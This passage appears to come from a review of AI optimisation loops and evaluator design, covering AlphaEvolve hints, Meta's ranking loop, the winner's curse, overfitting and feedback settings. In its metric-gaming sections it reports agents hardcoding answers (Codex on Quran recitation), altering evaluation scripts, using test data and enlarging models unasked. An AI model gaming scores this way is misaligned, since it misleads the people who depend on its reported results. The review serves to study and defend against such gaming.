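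Several of the problems also show what a hint can do.

| Problem | Result without the hint | Hint | Result with the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikodym sets in the plane (smaller is better) | q² minus a term of order q log q | a size of about q² − q^1.5 is possible | about q² − q^1.5 |
| Difference bases (lower is better) | no improvement on 2.6571 | code for a known construction | 2.6390 |
| Hardy–Littlewood inequality, generalizer mode (higher is better) | 1.5 | pointers to a published construction | about 1.533 |

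A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The grid is q points wide, and for large q the saving of q^1.5 is far greater than one of order q log q. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve the hint that sets of that size existed, but no method for finding them, and it began to find much smaller sets almost at once. One possible reason is that the known size ruled out approaches that could never reach it. The model may also have recalled published work in which that size appears.

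The other two hints supplied much of the idea. For difference bases, AlphaEvolve started from working code for the central construction and improved the result. In the Hardy–Littlewood problem, the programs mostly varied the construction in the hint, and their results stayed below the true value, which mathematicians had already proved to be about 1.5675.

In the researchers' experience, AlphaEvolve always did much better when a subject expert used it than when a non-expert did, and good advice in the prompt almost always improved the result. They did not run a controlled comparison or report the number of users or either group's scores. Experts may also have chosen more suitable problems or written better evaluators. The hint experiments make the claim plausible because each compares results on the same problem with and without one piece of knowledge. But these experiments are examples from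 a long project, and the researchers do not say how often they repeated each one.

When a problem had a famous answer, the way it was described made little difference. One task was to find the function that maximises a ratio in the Hausdorff–Young inequality. The answer is the bell-shaped Gaussian, and AlphaEvolve proposed it within about two iterations however much context the researchers gave. They think the language model recognised the problem. In another experiment, they said only that the problem had something to do with number theory. AlphaEvolve still worked out that the Möbius function, a basic tool of the field, was important, but its score of 0.938 was below the 0.9926 that mathematicians had obtained with the same method in the nineteenth century.

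AlphaEvolve also exposed a mistake its users had made about their own problem. In a problem about the roots of polynomials, the researchers thought they knew exactly which pairs of constants satisfied an inequality, and they set up AlphaEvolve to confirm it. Its results suggested that more pairs were possible. The researchers had overlooked the consequences of one of their own conditions, that the roots must sum to zero. The loop could reveal this because the evaluator already enforced the condition. The researchers turned the numerical results into two new conjectures, which another mathematician later proved.

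### How eleven mathematicians revised their problems

The hint experiments start from a finished problem statement, whereas *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* follows people while they write and rewrite one. Eleven mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe used AlphaEvolve on their own research problems for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments, an average of over 200 each. Some of them rarely wrote code. The study draws on interviews, messages and the records of the experiments.

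Each mathematician began with a 45-minute session in which the AlphaEvolve team helped formulate a first question. The mathematician then described a problem in a chat window, and an assistant drafted the problem statement, the starting program and the evaluator. A short test run on a single program showed the scores and a picture of the result. A second AI tool looked for known ways to cheat the evaluator. The mathematician could change the draft before starting an expensive run.

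A few users pasted in detailed problem descriptions, but most wrote a brief one and expected to correct what the assistant returned. One deliberately spent little time on the first version because it was easier to see what the assistant guessed and fix it. The researchers call this gradual discovery of what one wants to ask *intentmaking*.

Running the loop revealed faults in the first problem statement. One mathematician wanted to slice every edge of a geometric figure with as few flat cuts as possible. The score was the number of cuts, so it did not measure how close a failed attempt had come. The mathematician asked about partial scores, and the team suggested rewarding solutions that sliced most of the edges. The mathematician warned that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them. They settled on allowing missed edges during the search, with a large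 penalty for each. Complete solutions still ranked highest, and the score now guided the search toward them. Finding this version of the problem took knowledge of both the geometry and AlphaEvolve.

The mathematicians often launched a short run, watched where it went, then intervened by stopping it and starting a modified version. One participant's records show a series of brief runs on the same problem before any that lasted several days. Some revisions closed loopholes in the evaluator, and others followed from a better understanding of the question. There were so many variants that people had trouble remembering how they differed. When asked to change one function, the assistant sometimes damaged the rest of the evaluation code.

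The assistant also made some of the human effort harder to see. The AlphaEvolve team had learned through many months of trial and error which formulations worked. For instance, asking for a timed search for sphere arrangements worked better than asking for an arrangement directly. The team put this knowledge into the assistant's prompt, so a mathematician could write one sentence and receive a set-up that drew on it.

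Several people who helped create AlphaEvolve co-wrote the study, and the mathematicians could ask the team for advice and had no strict computing budget. People with less support might write more careful problem statements before their first run, or give up sooner. The study had no comparison group, so it describes how experts revised their problems but does not measure how much the revisions improved the results.

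### When to give a hint

Since AlphaEvolve tends to stay close to the advice it gets, a hint can also keep it from finding better answers. Cheng, Liu and colleagues saw this in the transaction-scheduling problem, where hints about processing transactions in batches led the loop to inferior designs. Without those hints, it found a policy that was 30% faster.

Hints helped in two other problems. The load-balancing loop began with a general prompt that contained little beyond an instruction to use optimisation techniques, and its score stopped improving after 12 iterations. The researchers then suggested allocating copies in proportion to demand. The model responded with Hamilton's method, an old procedure for dividing seats in the US Congress among the states, and the score rose by 28%. In Cloudcast, the task of copying data between clouds, progress stopped after eight iterations. A suggestion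 to send data along a shared tree of connections, instead of a separate path to each destination, raised the score by 48%. Runs that continued with the general prompt made no further progress.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues recommend describing the problem, the scoring and the necessary background precisely at the start, but holding back ideas for a solution until the score stops improving. This advice takes little effort to follow and fits all three cases, though three cases from one group are limited evidence. The hints that worked came after the researchers had seen where the loop was stuck, whereas the batching hint restricted a search that would have done well without it. The results do not show whether the timing of the hints or their quality made the difference, and a good hint at the start might have saved the wasted iterations.

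Waiting also changes the work people do. Somebody has to notice the plateau, understand the current program and know enough about the subject to suggest a different approach. Cheng, Liu and colleagues report run times of one to eight hours for their ten problems, excluding time spent on prompts, evaluators and other preparation. They estimate that preparation took a few hours to a few days per problem, but say it was too hard to measure consistently. For many of these problems, it may well have taken longer than the search.

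### Whether stronger models need less framing

Better models may reduce the need for expert hints more than the need for people to define the search space carefully. The AlphaEvolve mathematics study used models from 2025, and a better model might supply much of the study's expert advice by itself. But even a model that recalls a construction without being told cannot return a function with coefficients up to α₇ if the evaluator accepts only those up to α₃. It would have to notice the restriction and either get somebody to change it or have permission to change it itself.

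*How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) partly supports this view. The researchers let four coding agents decide which parts of a program to change and how to check the result. One was Codex with GPT-6-Astra, and the others used the Chinese models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The problems were scheduling jobs on a series of machines, finding the shortest route through many places, and three industrial planning competitions. For comparison, the researchers ran OpenEvolve, an open-source loop similar to AlphaEvolve, and ReEvo, an older method that needs a person to say which part of the algorithm to improve.

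The agents beat ReEvo on the scheduling problem without being told where to look. With the same language model, an agent also did better than OpenEvolve at improving EAX, an expert-written solver for the route problem, but OpenEvolve did better on scheduling. So people may no longer need to choose which function a capable agent should edit, an important part of setting up earlier loops. But the researchers still chose the problems and the scoring. They also compared whole systems and did not give the same agent both a bare and an expert problem statement, which would test the need for framing more directly.

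The agents had more trouble when they had to write a solver from scratch. They beat the human-designed algorithms they were compared with on scheduling, the simplest problem, but fell far behind expert solvers on the route problem and on two of the industrial competitions. When Lv and colleagues gave the agents EAX to improve, the agents' changes helped no more than simply adjusting one of its parameters would have.

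## The evaluator: deciding what counts as better

Coding agents can now choose which part of a program to change, but people still decide how to score the result. Writing an evaluator involves at least five decisions, and a mistake in any of them can cause a loop to make the wrong changes while its score keeps improving.

| Decision | What a person settles | What a mistake can do |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Which number stands for the goal | The loop improves the number but not the thing people wanted |
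| Data split | Which data train a candidate, score it during the search and test the final version | Candidates do well on familiar data and badly on new data |
| Constraints | What a candidate must not break or make worse | The loop gives up speed or correctness for a better score |
| Noise threshold | How large a gain must be to count | If it is too low, lucky candidates pass; if it is too high, small real gains fail |
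| Acceptance rule | Whether to keep, repair or drop a candidate | A strict rule drops ideas that need several steps, and a loose one lets faults build up |

The loop scores candidates on *validation data* during the search. *Held-out data* play no part in the search, so testing on them can show whether a gain is real.

### Meta's search-ranking loop

Engineers at Meta had to replace their metric after a first attempt. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes their loop, which improves a model that ranks the search queries to suggest when somebody taps the search bar but hasn't typed anything yet.

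The first version of the loop scored changes by click AUPRC, which measures how well a model picks out the suggestions people click. The loop kept 10 of 64 changes, but gains on this score did not reliably carry over to live use. The score gave too much weight to direct navigation, where people are heading for a particular destination and their clicks are trivial to predict.

The engineers replaced it with a weighted error:

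L = 0.3 × click error + 0.7 × downstream error

The downstream error measures how poorly the model predicts what people do after a click. Both errors are normalised entropies, which compare the model's predictions with always guessing the average rate, and lower is better. The weights came from earlier experiments, in which improvements in predicting downstream actions matched live results more closely than improvements in predicting clicks alone. The existing model's errors were 0.7056 and 0.6421, so the loop began at 0.3 × 0.7056 + 0.7 × 0.6421 ≈ 0.661.

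In the second version, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed and wrote about seven changes at a time. Each typically took three and a half hours to train and evaluate on 64 graphics processors. Over 31 days, the loop completed 1,097 candidate runs and accepted 325. The weighted error fell by 0.0224. The downstream error fell more (by 0.0273) than the click error (by 0.0110), as one would expect from the weights. The two changes that contributed most to the final model both altered how it trains on downstream actions.

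Li and colleagues then tested the final model on live users for over a week. Search volume rose by 0.23% (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.38%). This is better evidence than the offline score, because the loop could not tune its changes to the live test. But the new model also made the search page slower to appear. The objective did not penalize slowness, so people had to weigh the delay against the extra searches. A limit on delay in the evaluator might have prevented the slowdown, though it could also have ruled out some of the changes behind the gain.

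Besides choosing the objective, the engineers suggested ideas when progress stalled, recorded directions that had failed and reviewed the final model. In the first version, the agent failed eight times in a row to improve the settings of the training algorithm before an engineer pointed it to the model's architecture. A longer run would probably not have replaced this work, because the second version found its best model well before the campaign ended.

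### How often luck passes the threshold

Two training runs of the same model give slightly different scores because training involves some randomness. To measure this variation, the engineers trained a *variance probe* with each group of candidates. A candidate had to beat the probe by at least 0.0005, a threshold they based on the average difference among earlier probe runs.

Two assumptions make it possible to estimate how many useless changes would pass. One is that "average difference" means the average absolute difference between repeat runs. The other is that these differences follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around zero, with standard deviation σ. The average absolute difference is then

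σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ

A change with no effect has about a 21% chance of beating the probe by more than 0.80 standard deviations, which is enough to pass.

If none of the 1,097 candidates had any effect, about 233 (21%) would still have passed. In fact, 325 (29.6%) passed. Under these assumptions, luck could explain many of the acceptances but probably not all. The calculation cannot show how many of the 325 were real improvements, because harmful changes pass less than 21% of the time and useful ones more often. Li and colleagues advise readers to treat the acceptances as "search decisions".

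The total gain is also a reason for caution. If 325 changes had each lowered the error by 0.0005 and the effects had added up, the error would have fallen by 0.16, about seven times the actual amount. The loop did not carry every accepted change forward, and some that it did carry forward made the objective worse. The agent reversed one harmful change only after 18 more experiments.

A stricter test either rejects more real gains or takes more computing time. Doubling the threshold would let through only about 5.5% of useless changes, but it would also reject more of the small useful ones. Training every candidate and probe four times and comparing the averages would let through the same share of useless changes, but would take four times as much computing time. Retraining only the candidates that pass, next to a new probe, would take less. A useless change would then have to pass by chance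 twice, which happens less than 5% of the time, and Meta's campaign would have needed only about 30% more candidate runs.

### Replacing step-by-step approval with a score

Wu and Hsieh (2026), in *Closing the Auto-Research Loop*, ran a similar loop on a model that ranks accommodation for Trip.com Group, an online travel company. Their score averages six measurements of ranking quality on seven days of data the model has not seen. The measurements cover three kinds of user behaviour, including clicks and conversions, in two kinds of search.

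They conclude that this one number helped the loop more than any component of the agent. The scientist and the language models could both check it, so the loop could keep or revert changes without a person approving each step. The scientist still set the goals, sometimes redirected the work, and broke ties when three language models disagreed. A model designed by people had improved the score by 0.118 percentage points in about a month. The loop added 0.083 points in about one more week, using roughly ten times as much computing.

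Their acceptance rule was less strict than the one in autoresearch, because the language models could choose to repair a version that scored worse. In one version, the agent joined five separate records of a user's behaviour into one long sequence, which lowered the gain over the old model from 0.118 to 0.068 points. The next version kept this design but reduced the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, and the gain rose to 0.159. A rule that rejects every version with a worse score would have discarded the design.

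All of these figures come from single runs. Wu and Hsieh point out that one step, worth 0.002 points, is too small to distinguish from chance, and without repeat runs nobody can say how reliable the larger steps are.

The agent also occasionally wrote code that improved the score but was wrong. In some cases it made the model larger without being asked. A larger model may predict better regardless of the idea being tested, so a gain that came from the size can be wrongly attributed to the idea. It also costs more to run. Wu and Hsieh relied on people to catch such faults by reading the agent's notes on each version. An automatic check on model size would catch this one, but somebody has to think to add it.

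### Why the winning score is usually too high

Even when the metric and the code are sound, the highest score among many candidates tends to overstate that candidate's quality. Each score is true quality plus some error, and picking the highest favours candidates whose error happened to be positive. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, estimate its size for loops that keep whatever scores better.

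Suppose the true effects of the candidates have standard deviation s, and the evaluator measures each effect with an independent error of standard deviation e. On average, the real share of the winner's measured advantage over the average candidate is

s² / (s² + e²)

The error depends on the number of test questions, n:

e = √(v/n)

where v is larger when the old and new versions disagree on more questions. Take v = 0.1, which is within the range that Hu and Tang measured, and s = 3 percentage points. With 16 questions, e is about 7.9 points, and only 13% of the winner's advantage is real. With 256 questions, e is about 2 points, and 70% is real.

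Hu and Tang tested this on Qwen open-weight language models, which rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting banking queries and solving arithmetic problems. Each loop reused the same validation questions throughout, and 600 held-out questions measured its real accuracy. The final validation scores were 13 to 20 percentage points too high with 16 validation questions, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. In the banking loops with 16 questions, the validation score rose by 12.5 points with no real improvement in accuracy.

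None of the stricter acceptance rules tested did better over whole runs than keeping every version with a higher score. On question classification, a standard significance test lost 7 to 12 points of real accuracy because it rejected so many useful changes. Choosing a candidate on half of the questions and confirming it on the other half did not help either. One possible reason is that a candidate that wins by luck becomes the version later candidates have to beat, so even a loose rule becomes stricter as the loop goes on.

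This result weakens the case for retraining Meta's accepted candidates, but retraining may still be worthwhile. Splitting 16 questions in two leaves fewer for each comparison, whereas another training run adds new evidence. Hu and Tang also used fairly small models that edited only prompts, so the result may not hold for code.

Choosing the best attempt gets harder as the number of attempts grows. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared ways of running coding agents on Kaggle-style competitions. When the agents made many independent attempts, the one with the highest validation score finished 6.8 percentile points below the best one on the hidden test. The gap was 1.9 points for one long session, perhaps because the agent reused the same validation procedure throughout. Running three long sessions side by side produced better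 solutions, but the agents' validation scores often failed to identify them, so the submitted results were about as good as those from one session.

### Overfitting to the validation score

The winner's curse requires only random error. A loop can also *overfit*, meaning that it adapts its artifact to the particular data it works with. Nie and colleagues show this in one run on the Spaceship Titanic task. At every step, the language model rewrote the pipeline, which then trained a new model from scratch. The optimiser saw four validation scores, but the winning version was chosen only by F1, which combines two kinds of classification error.

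In this run, successive rewrites of the pipeline code suited the training data better and better but performed worse on new data, even though every model was new. Nie and colleagues call this *meta-overfitting* because the fault builds up in the pipeline code, whereas ordinary overfitting happens within a single model that fits its training data too closely. A single run cannot show how common the pattern is.

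*Cua-speedrun* (2026), a paper on the speed of agents that operate computers, contains a more extreme example. A coding agent searched for a way to estimate an AI model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. It developed its methods on results from six models, while the researchers kept a seventh model's results hidden. Over 34 candidate methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but the error on the seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00 because the search had overfitted to the other six.

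Six models are very little data, and overfitting can be slight when there is more. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, gave Claude-based agents eight machine-learning tasks, each with at least 5,000 validation examples. In one experiment, a fresh agent received only the training data and a summary of the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens, and it largely matched the original performance. A summary that short can hold little information about quirks of the validation data, so the gains must have come mostly from strategies that work in general.

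In another experiment, the evaluator returned only whether a new model beat the best one so far. The agents did as well as with full scores, or better. This restriction also puts a limit on overfitting, because the agent's choices can depend on the validation data only through a series of yes-or-no answers. Suppose an agent submits up to 50 models and stops after seven improvements. There are N ≈ 14 million ways in which the answers could lead to the seventh improvement. With n validation examples and an allowed probability of error δ, the validation accuracy differs from the true accuracy by at most

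√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

For n = 5,000 and δ = 0.05/7, this is about 4.7 percentage points. Dividing 0.05 by seven ensures that the limits for the seven improvements all hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. The actual gap can be much smaller.

Bertran and colleagues also made the agents overfit by giving them access to the validation data and telling them to maximise the score at all costs. The validation result was then more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The size of the validation set and the agent's access to it probably explain much of the difference between their findings and those of Hu and Tang.

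Some apparent overfitting comes from inconsistent evaluation. In earlier systems for Kaggle competitions, agents often split the data themselves and reported their own scores, so a candidate could win because of a favourable split. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) also saw bugs that gave a perfect validation score regardless of the data. They used the same split for all candidates, hid the answers from the agents and ran the evaluator where the agents could not access it. With this protocol, the average result rose from the 72nd percentile of human competitors after 24 hours to the 76th after 72 hours. Without it, the average stayed at about the 57th percentile. Using a separate set of data to choose the final version made almost no difference, which suggests that the agents had not memorised the data that guided their search.

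### Metric gaming

*Metric gaming* means raising the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. AlphaEvolve did this by exploiting errors in numerical scoring. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) notes that loops with a single score can also raise it by changing random seeds or narrowing the validation data.

The Quran recitation experiment in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* had such a loophole by accident. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each had three runs to build a program that finds the verses in a transcript and separates them. The evaluator scored the programs on recordings whose transcripts the agents could see, and its error report printed the correct verses. Codex's error was about a tenth of Claude Code's, largely because it wrote answers for individual recordings into the program, which the instructions did not forbid. Codex's final programs each contained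 19 to 41 verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none.

The researchers then set aside 107 recordings as a hidden test, removed the correct answers from the error report, told both agents about the test and isolated the runs from each other. Codex stopped hardcoding verses, and its large lead disappeared. The researchers made all four changes together, so the experiment cannot show which ones mattered. An agent that games one evaluator can still produce the better program under another. On the hidden recordings, Codex's programs still found and separated verses more accurately than Claude Code's, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121.

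The overall score gave the opposite impression. It added up three errors, one of which measured whether the program rejected recordings that were not recitation. The hidden test had only two such recordings, so a single mistake added 0.5 to the total. Codex made one such mistake in its three runs, which raised its average overall error to 0.251, twice Claude Code's. Someone who saw only the total would have chosen the wrong agent for the main task, or at least missed how little evidence supported the choice.

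Closing loopholes can take a lot of human work. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) first gave agents published scientific benchmarks in their original form. The agents severely gamed 5 of 12 tasks by reporting results on a favourable part of the test data, using test data to choose a model, altering the evaluation script or hardcoding the outputs. Many of the original projects had no clear metric or fixed data split, which made such gaming possible.

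For the main experiment, the researchers reproduced each benchmark's published result, fixed the splits and hid the test data. Two people checked every task. A separate agent then ran the final test, and another inspected each run for cheating. The auditing agents flagged no runs across 25 tasks. They recognised every known case of cheating from the pilot, so a weak audit alone does not explain the clean result, but they could have missed methods nobody had seen before.

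### Which remedies work

A held-out test is the most reliable way to measure a loop's true gain. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the budget for a loop with 16 validation questions. The test removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 percentage points to 5.7. That error is still too large for measuring small gains, which would take a few hundred questions.

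The held-out test corrects the estimate but does not improve the artifact, while a larger validation set sometimes does. On question classification, the smallest model's real gain rose from 14 points with 16 validation questions to 24 points with 256, but arithmetic showed no clear benefit.

Held-out data also lose their value if people keep changing the loop in response to results on those data. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) criticises research loops that use the same score to guide the search and certify its outcome, and argues for a separate, protected check. Correcting statistically for the number of attempts does not remove this need. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) argues that the search can optimise against the correction too once it is part of the loop.

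Using several metrics helps people notice damage that a single score misses. Meta's engineers knew the search page had become slower because they measured speed separately in the live test. Somebody still has to decide how much delay an improvement is worth, and an agent may still give the extra metrics little weight. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports that extra metrics, explanations of why each one mattered, and human checks between runs together reduced one agent's fixation on its main metric but did not eliminate it.

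Repeat runs help when chance affects the score. *Build, Don't Play* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes agents that develop a player for the video game Hearthstone Battlegrounds, where luck affects every match. The system compares versions over several random seeds, the numbers that determine the game's random events. Before releasing a version, it checks the result again on seeds it did not use to choose that version. This second check became a rule after an earlier error and has since stopped the release of some candidates. However, repetition cannot fix a bad metric. A ranking model that wins because of an unnoticed size advantage will probably win on every seed.

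## The feedback settings: what the model sees before each change

An evaluator can return more than a score. It may test an AI agent on dozens of tasks, and each run may leave a log of hundreds of steps. People decide how much of this goes into the learning context. They choose the wording of the feedback and how many steps from each run (the *credit horizon*), how many independent trials (the *batch size*) and how much of the loop's history to include.

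### Scores, attributes and directions

*The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers* (Nie, Kolobov and colleagues, 2024), an early study of these choices that dates from 2023, illustrates them with feedback on a cup of coffee. A low rating gives only a score. A complaint that the temperature isn't right identifies what to change but not in which direction. "Too hot" also gives the direction, and the paper calls this *directional feedback*.

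They tested all three kinds by asking a language model to find the two numbers that make a hidden function as small as possible. One of the four functions was the Booth function:

J(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + 2x₂ − 7)² + (2x₁ + x₂ − 5)²

Suppose the model guesses (0, 0). The score is 49 + 25 = 74. The slopes of J there are −34 for x₁ and −38 for x₂, so increasing either number lowers the score. The lowest point is at (1, 3). With score-only feedback, the model sees only the 74. With non-directional feedback, it receives an instruction to change x₂, which has the steeper slope. With directional feedback, it sees both slopes and can work out that both numbers should go up.

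The model had ten guesses per trial. With scores alone, GPT-3.5 often failed to find the lowest point, while GPT-4 could usually make some progress by studying its earlier guesses. Both did better when they also received directional feedback. In another condition, the model saw only scores but first used its past attempts to write itself advice on what to change. This worked better than scores alone but worse than true directional feedback. So even in 2023, a model could do part of the engineer's job of turning scores into advice, at least on problems with two unknowns.

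Current tools support this kind of information. In *optimize_anything* (2026), a general library for improvement loops, the evaluator returns a score and "side information", such as error messages, results for each test or an image of the output. Somebody still has to write an evaluator that produces the side information.

### Messages written before the run

Nie and colleagues used *staged feedback* in their Kaggle and Atari experiments. Before the run, an engineer divides the possible scores into bands and writes a message for each. After every evaluation, the loop adds the message for the current band to the learning context. For Spaceship Titanic, the bands used F1, the combined measure of classification error, on the validation data:

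| Validation F1 | Advice in the message |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Improve the features and the preprocessing |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | Consider balancing the classes |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | Fine-tune the training settings |
| 0.8 or higher | Concentrate on preventing overfitting |

The engineer supplies this guidance once, and the loop uses it throughout the run. It resembles the hints that Cheng, Liu and colleagues gave when their searches stalled, but the score triggers it, so nobody has to watch. The engineer therefore has to guess in advance what the program will need at each score level.

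Some of the guesses in these experiments were poor. The two classes in Spaceship Titanic are almost the same size, so there was little to balance. The messages for the game Breakout implied that about 350 points wins, although the researchers' own description of the game gives 864. Someone who reads the logs can correct a message like that, but an unattended loop will repeat it after every evaluation in that band.

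Staged feedback also requires knowing what a good score is. That is easy for Pong, which ends at 21 points, but much harder for an open mathematical problem. Nie and colleagues did not run the same loops without the staged messages, so their experiments don't show how much the messages helped.

### Full records or summaries

A summary saves space in the learning context but can leave out the detail that explains a failure. *MoMHa* (2026), a system that improves agent harnesses, compared three kinds of feedback on a text-classification task. The best accuracy was 41.0% with scores only, 34.9% with scores and a written summary, and 57.0% with full records of each example. Full records probably helped because the harness called a language model several times per example, and the summaries did not show which call had gone wrong. With the full record, the optimiser could fix that call without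 changing the others.

The result comes from one artificial task, and the accuracies are the best scores from each search, which tend to be too high. *JET* (2026), which uses an automated judge to score agent programs, reports a smaller effect. Showing the model the judge's written diagnosis along with the score raised the average reward on held-out tasks from 0.661 to 0.687. Diagnoses are probably most useful when a program has many parts and the score doesn't show which one failed. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) goes further by keeping a separate record for each component.

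### How many steps to include

A full record of a long task may not fit in the learning context, or may cost too much to include every time. Nie and colleagues tested shorter records by having a language model write programs that play eight Atari games. The programs received the positions of the objects on the screen and returned a move.

In one condition, the optimiser saw a single move and its immediate reward before each edit. In the other, it saw 400 steps of play in Pong, 300 in Breakout, 25 in Space Invaders and 100 in each of the other five games. Both conditions began with the same program, and each had five trials per game. The researchers then scored the programs on much longer play, usually 4,000 steps.

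Longer records gave better results in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Asterix, while single steps did better in Freeway, Enduro, Q*bert and Seaquest. Nie and colleagues suggest that Space Invaders requires coordinating shooting and dodging, which have delayed effects, while Freeway may reward frequent small corrections. But an even split is also the most likely result if the length of the record made no consistent difference. The experiment is evidence against a general advantage for longer records, but it is weaker evidence for any explanation of why particular games favoured one or the other.

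Single steps did surprisingly well. The researchers list 30 edits per run for Freeway. If that applied to both conditions, the optimiser saw 30 moves in total in the one-step condition and 3,000 in the other. It can't have learned much about the game from 30 moves.

This may be partly because people had already told the model a lot. In Pong, the starting program moved at random, but its docstrings gave the positions of the walls and paddles, how the ball bounces, and when to move up or down. From this description and what it learned about Pong in training, a model could write a reasonable player. The horizon may matter more when people write less documentation, because the optimiser then has to learn more from the record, but nobody has tested this directly.

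### How many trials to include

Showing the optimiser several independent examples at once should make it less likely to write a fix that works for only one. Nie and colleagues tested batch sizes of 1, 3 and 5 on eight tasks from BigBench Extra Hard, a set of difficult language and reasoning problems. The optimiser edited a prompt and a small function that extracts the answer from the model's reply. For each example in the batch, it saw the question, the model's answer and feedback on whether that answer was right. Every run had 15 edits, 15 training questions, 10 validation questions and usually more than 175 test questions. The numbers below are average test accuracies over three runs.

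| Task | Batch of 1 | Batch of 3 | Batch of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck Languages | 18.3% | 6.3% | **19.0%** |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | **38.9%** | 20.0% |
| Linguini | 14.9% | **23.4%** | 17.0% |
| Causal Understanding | 37.5% | 40.8% | **53.1%** |
| Disambiguation QA | **53.7%** | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Boolean Expressions | 17.7% | **23.8%** | 15.4% |
| Movie Recommendation | **88.9%** | 68.3% | 81.0% |
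| Boardgame QA | **34.1%** | 27.8% | 27.6% |

No batch size was best on every task. A batch of 3 did best on three tasks but had the lowest average over all eight, at 32.4%, compared with 37.4% for single examples and 35.7% for batches of 5. A run with batches of 5 required answers to 75 training questions, five times as many as a run with single examples, but the average result was no better.

Several of the wins are too small to trust. On Dyck Languages, the scores for batches of 1 and 5 differ by 0.7 points, while the standard errors are 4.9 and 3.1 points. Choosing the final prompt added more noise, because with 10 validation questions one lucky answer changes the score by 10 points. The result is clearer on Boolean Expressions, where the scores for the best two batch sizes differ by about six points and the standard errors are below one point.

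The best batch size also changed with the software. On Causal Understanding, batches of 5 were best in the main experiment, but when the researchers repeated it with DSPy, another library for optimising prompts, single examples scored 47.2% and batches of 5 only 27.8%. An engineer who switches tools therefore can't assume the same batch size will still work well.

These runs and the Atari runs used the same model as the Kaggle experiments of early 2025. That model is now old, so the specific numbers are of little use. More recent work has found different values. *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports the best results with 10 to 15 errors per batch and slightly worse results with more.

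The kind of example the optimiser sees also matters. *What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) compared nine ways of choosing these examples, on five datasets with a small Qwen model. Showing only failures raised accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 34.0% to 67.7%, but lowered it on graduate-level science questions from 65.3% to 62.2%. No method was best on every dataset. The study ran only one search for each combination of method and dataset, so some of the differences are probably luck, though the mathematics gain is too large to dismiss.

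### What the loop remembers

A narrow view of the failures may do little harm if the loop builds on its earlier edits. In *Lineage Is Memory*, Yang and Shi (2026) varied these two factors independently across 1,750 runs. The optimiser always edited the original prompt or program in some runs, and the best version so far in others. With each arrangement, the feedback ranged from no failures to a summary of every failure.

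Editing the best version so far mattered more than giving the model fuller feedback. Across seven tasks, a loop that edited the best version and showed the model only the first four failures reached 94.6% accuracy on held-out data. A loop that returned to the original every time reached 78.9%, even though it showed the model a summary of all failures that included the correct answers.

Once an edit solves some of the failed cases, they drop off the list and the model sees the next four. On the tasks where the loop had rules to learn, the model saw between 46% and 86% of the examples over a run, though never more than four at a time. Showing a summary of everything gave an early lead, but the narrower feedback caught up by the fourth round. Yang and Shi built most of these tasks around hidden rules that a loop can learn one by one, which favours the narrower feedback, but they saw the same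 pattern with the much newer Claude Haiku 5.5.

One added instruction had a larger effect than most of the feedback settings. The Banking77 task required the model to sort bank customers' questions into 12 categories whose names appeared only in the feedback. The loop scored 37.2%, well behind a competing optimiser. Yang and Shi read the logs and noticed that many of the names were missing from the prompt. They added a one-sentence instruction to copy every task-specific fact from the feedback, and accuracy rose to 85.6%. The same instruction lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 59.2% on a translation task whose prompt already contained all the category names.

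As with the circle-packing prompt, reporting only the final 85.6% would leave out the work of comparing two optimisers and finding the missing names.

A long memory can also hinder the model. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents make smaller edits and reason less as their sessions grow. On a programming-contest problem, edits shrank from around 100 lines to a few. The researchers gave 30 more attempts to each agent that had stopped making progress. Some agents continued as before, while others restarted with only the best program so far.

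| Set-up | Gain if it continued | Cost | Gain if it restarted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | $6.66 | 4.5% | $3.44 |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | $27.51 | 7.0% | $13.97 |
| Four agents sharing programs | 1.4% | $24.67 | 9.2% | $15.32 |

Restarting cost less because the agents no longer had to process a long history on every turn. Each gain is an average of three runs on a single problem, and the gains after restarting varied a lot. But a team that restarted three times also outperformed both a single agent and four separate agents on all four tasks in the main experiment, including Karpathy's autoresearch.

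*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) gives the opposite advice on records. Its optimiser kept rediscovering similar fixes unless it had a log of earlier edits and their results. The resources needed for testing may explain the disagreement, since repeating a failed idea wastes little when a test needs few, but a full test of an agent can need many. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) suggest a compromise in *Stateless Language Agents*. Their agents start each experiment without the previous conversation and coordinate through records kept outside it. On a task of speeding up low-level code, this approach matched the final result of the strongest competing method with 14.5 times fewer tokens.

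### The 2026 harness sweep

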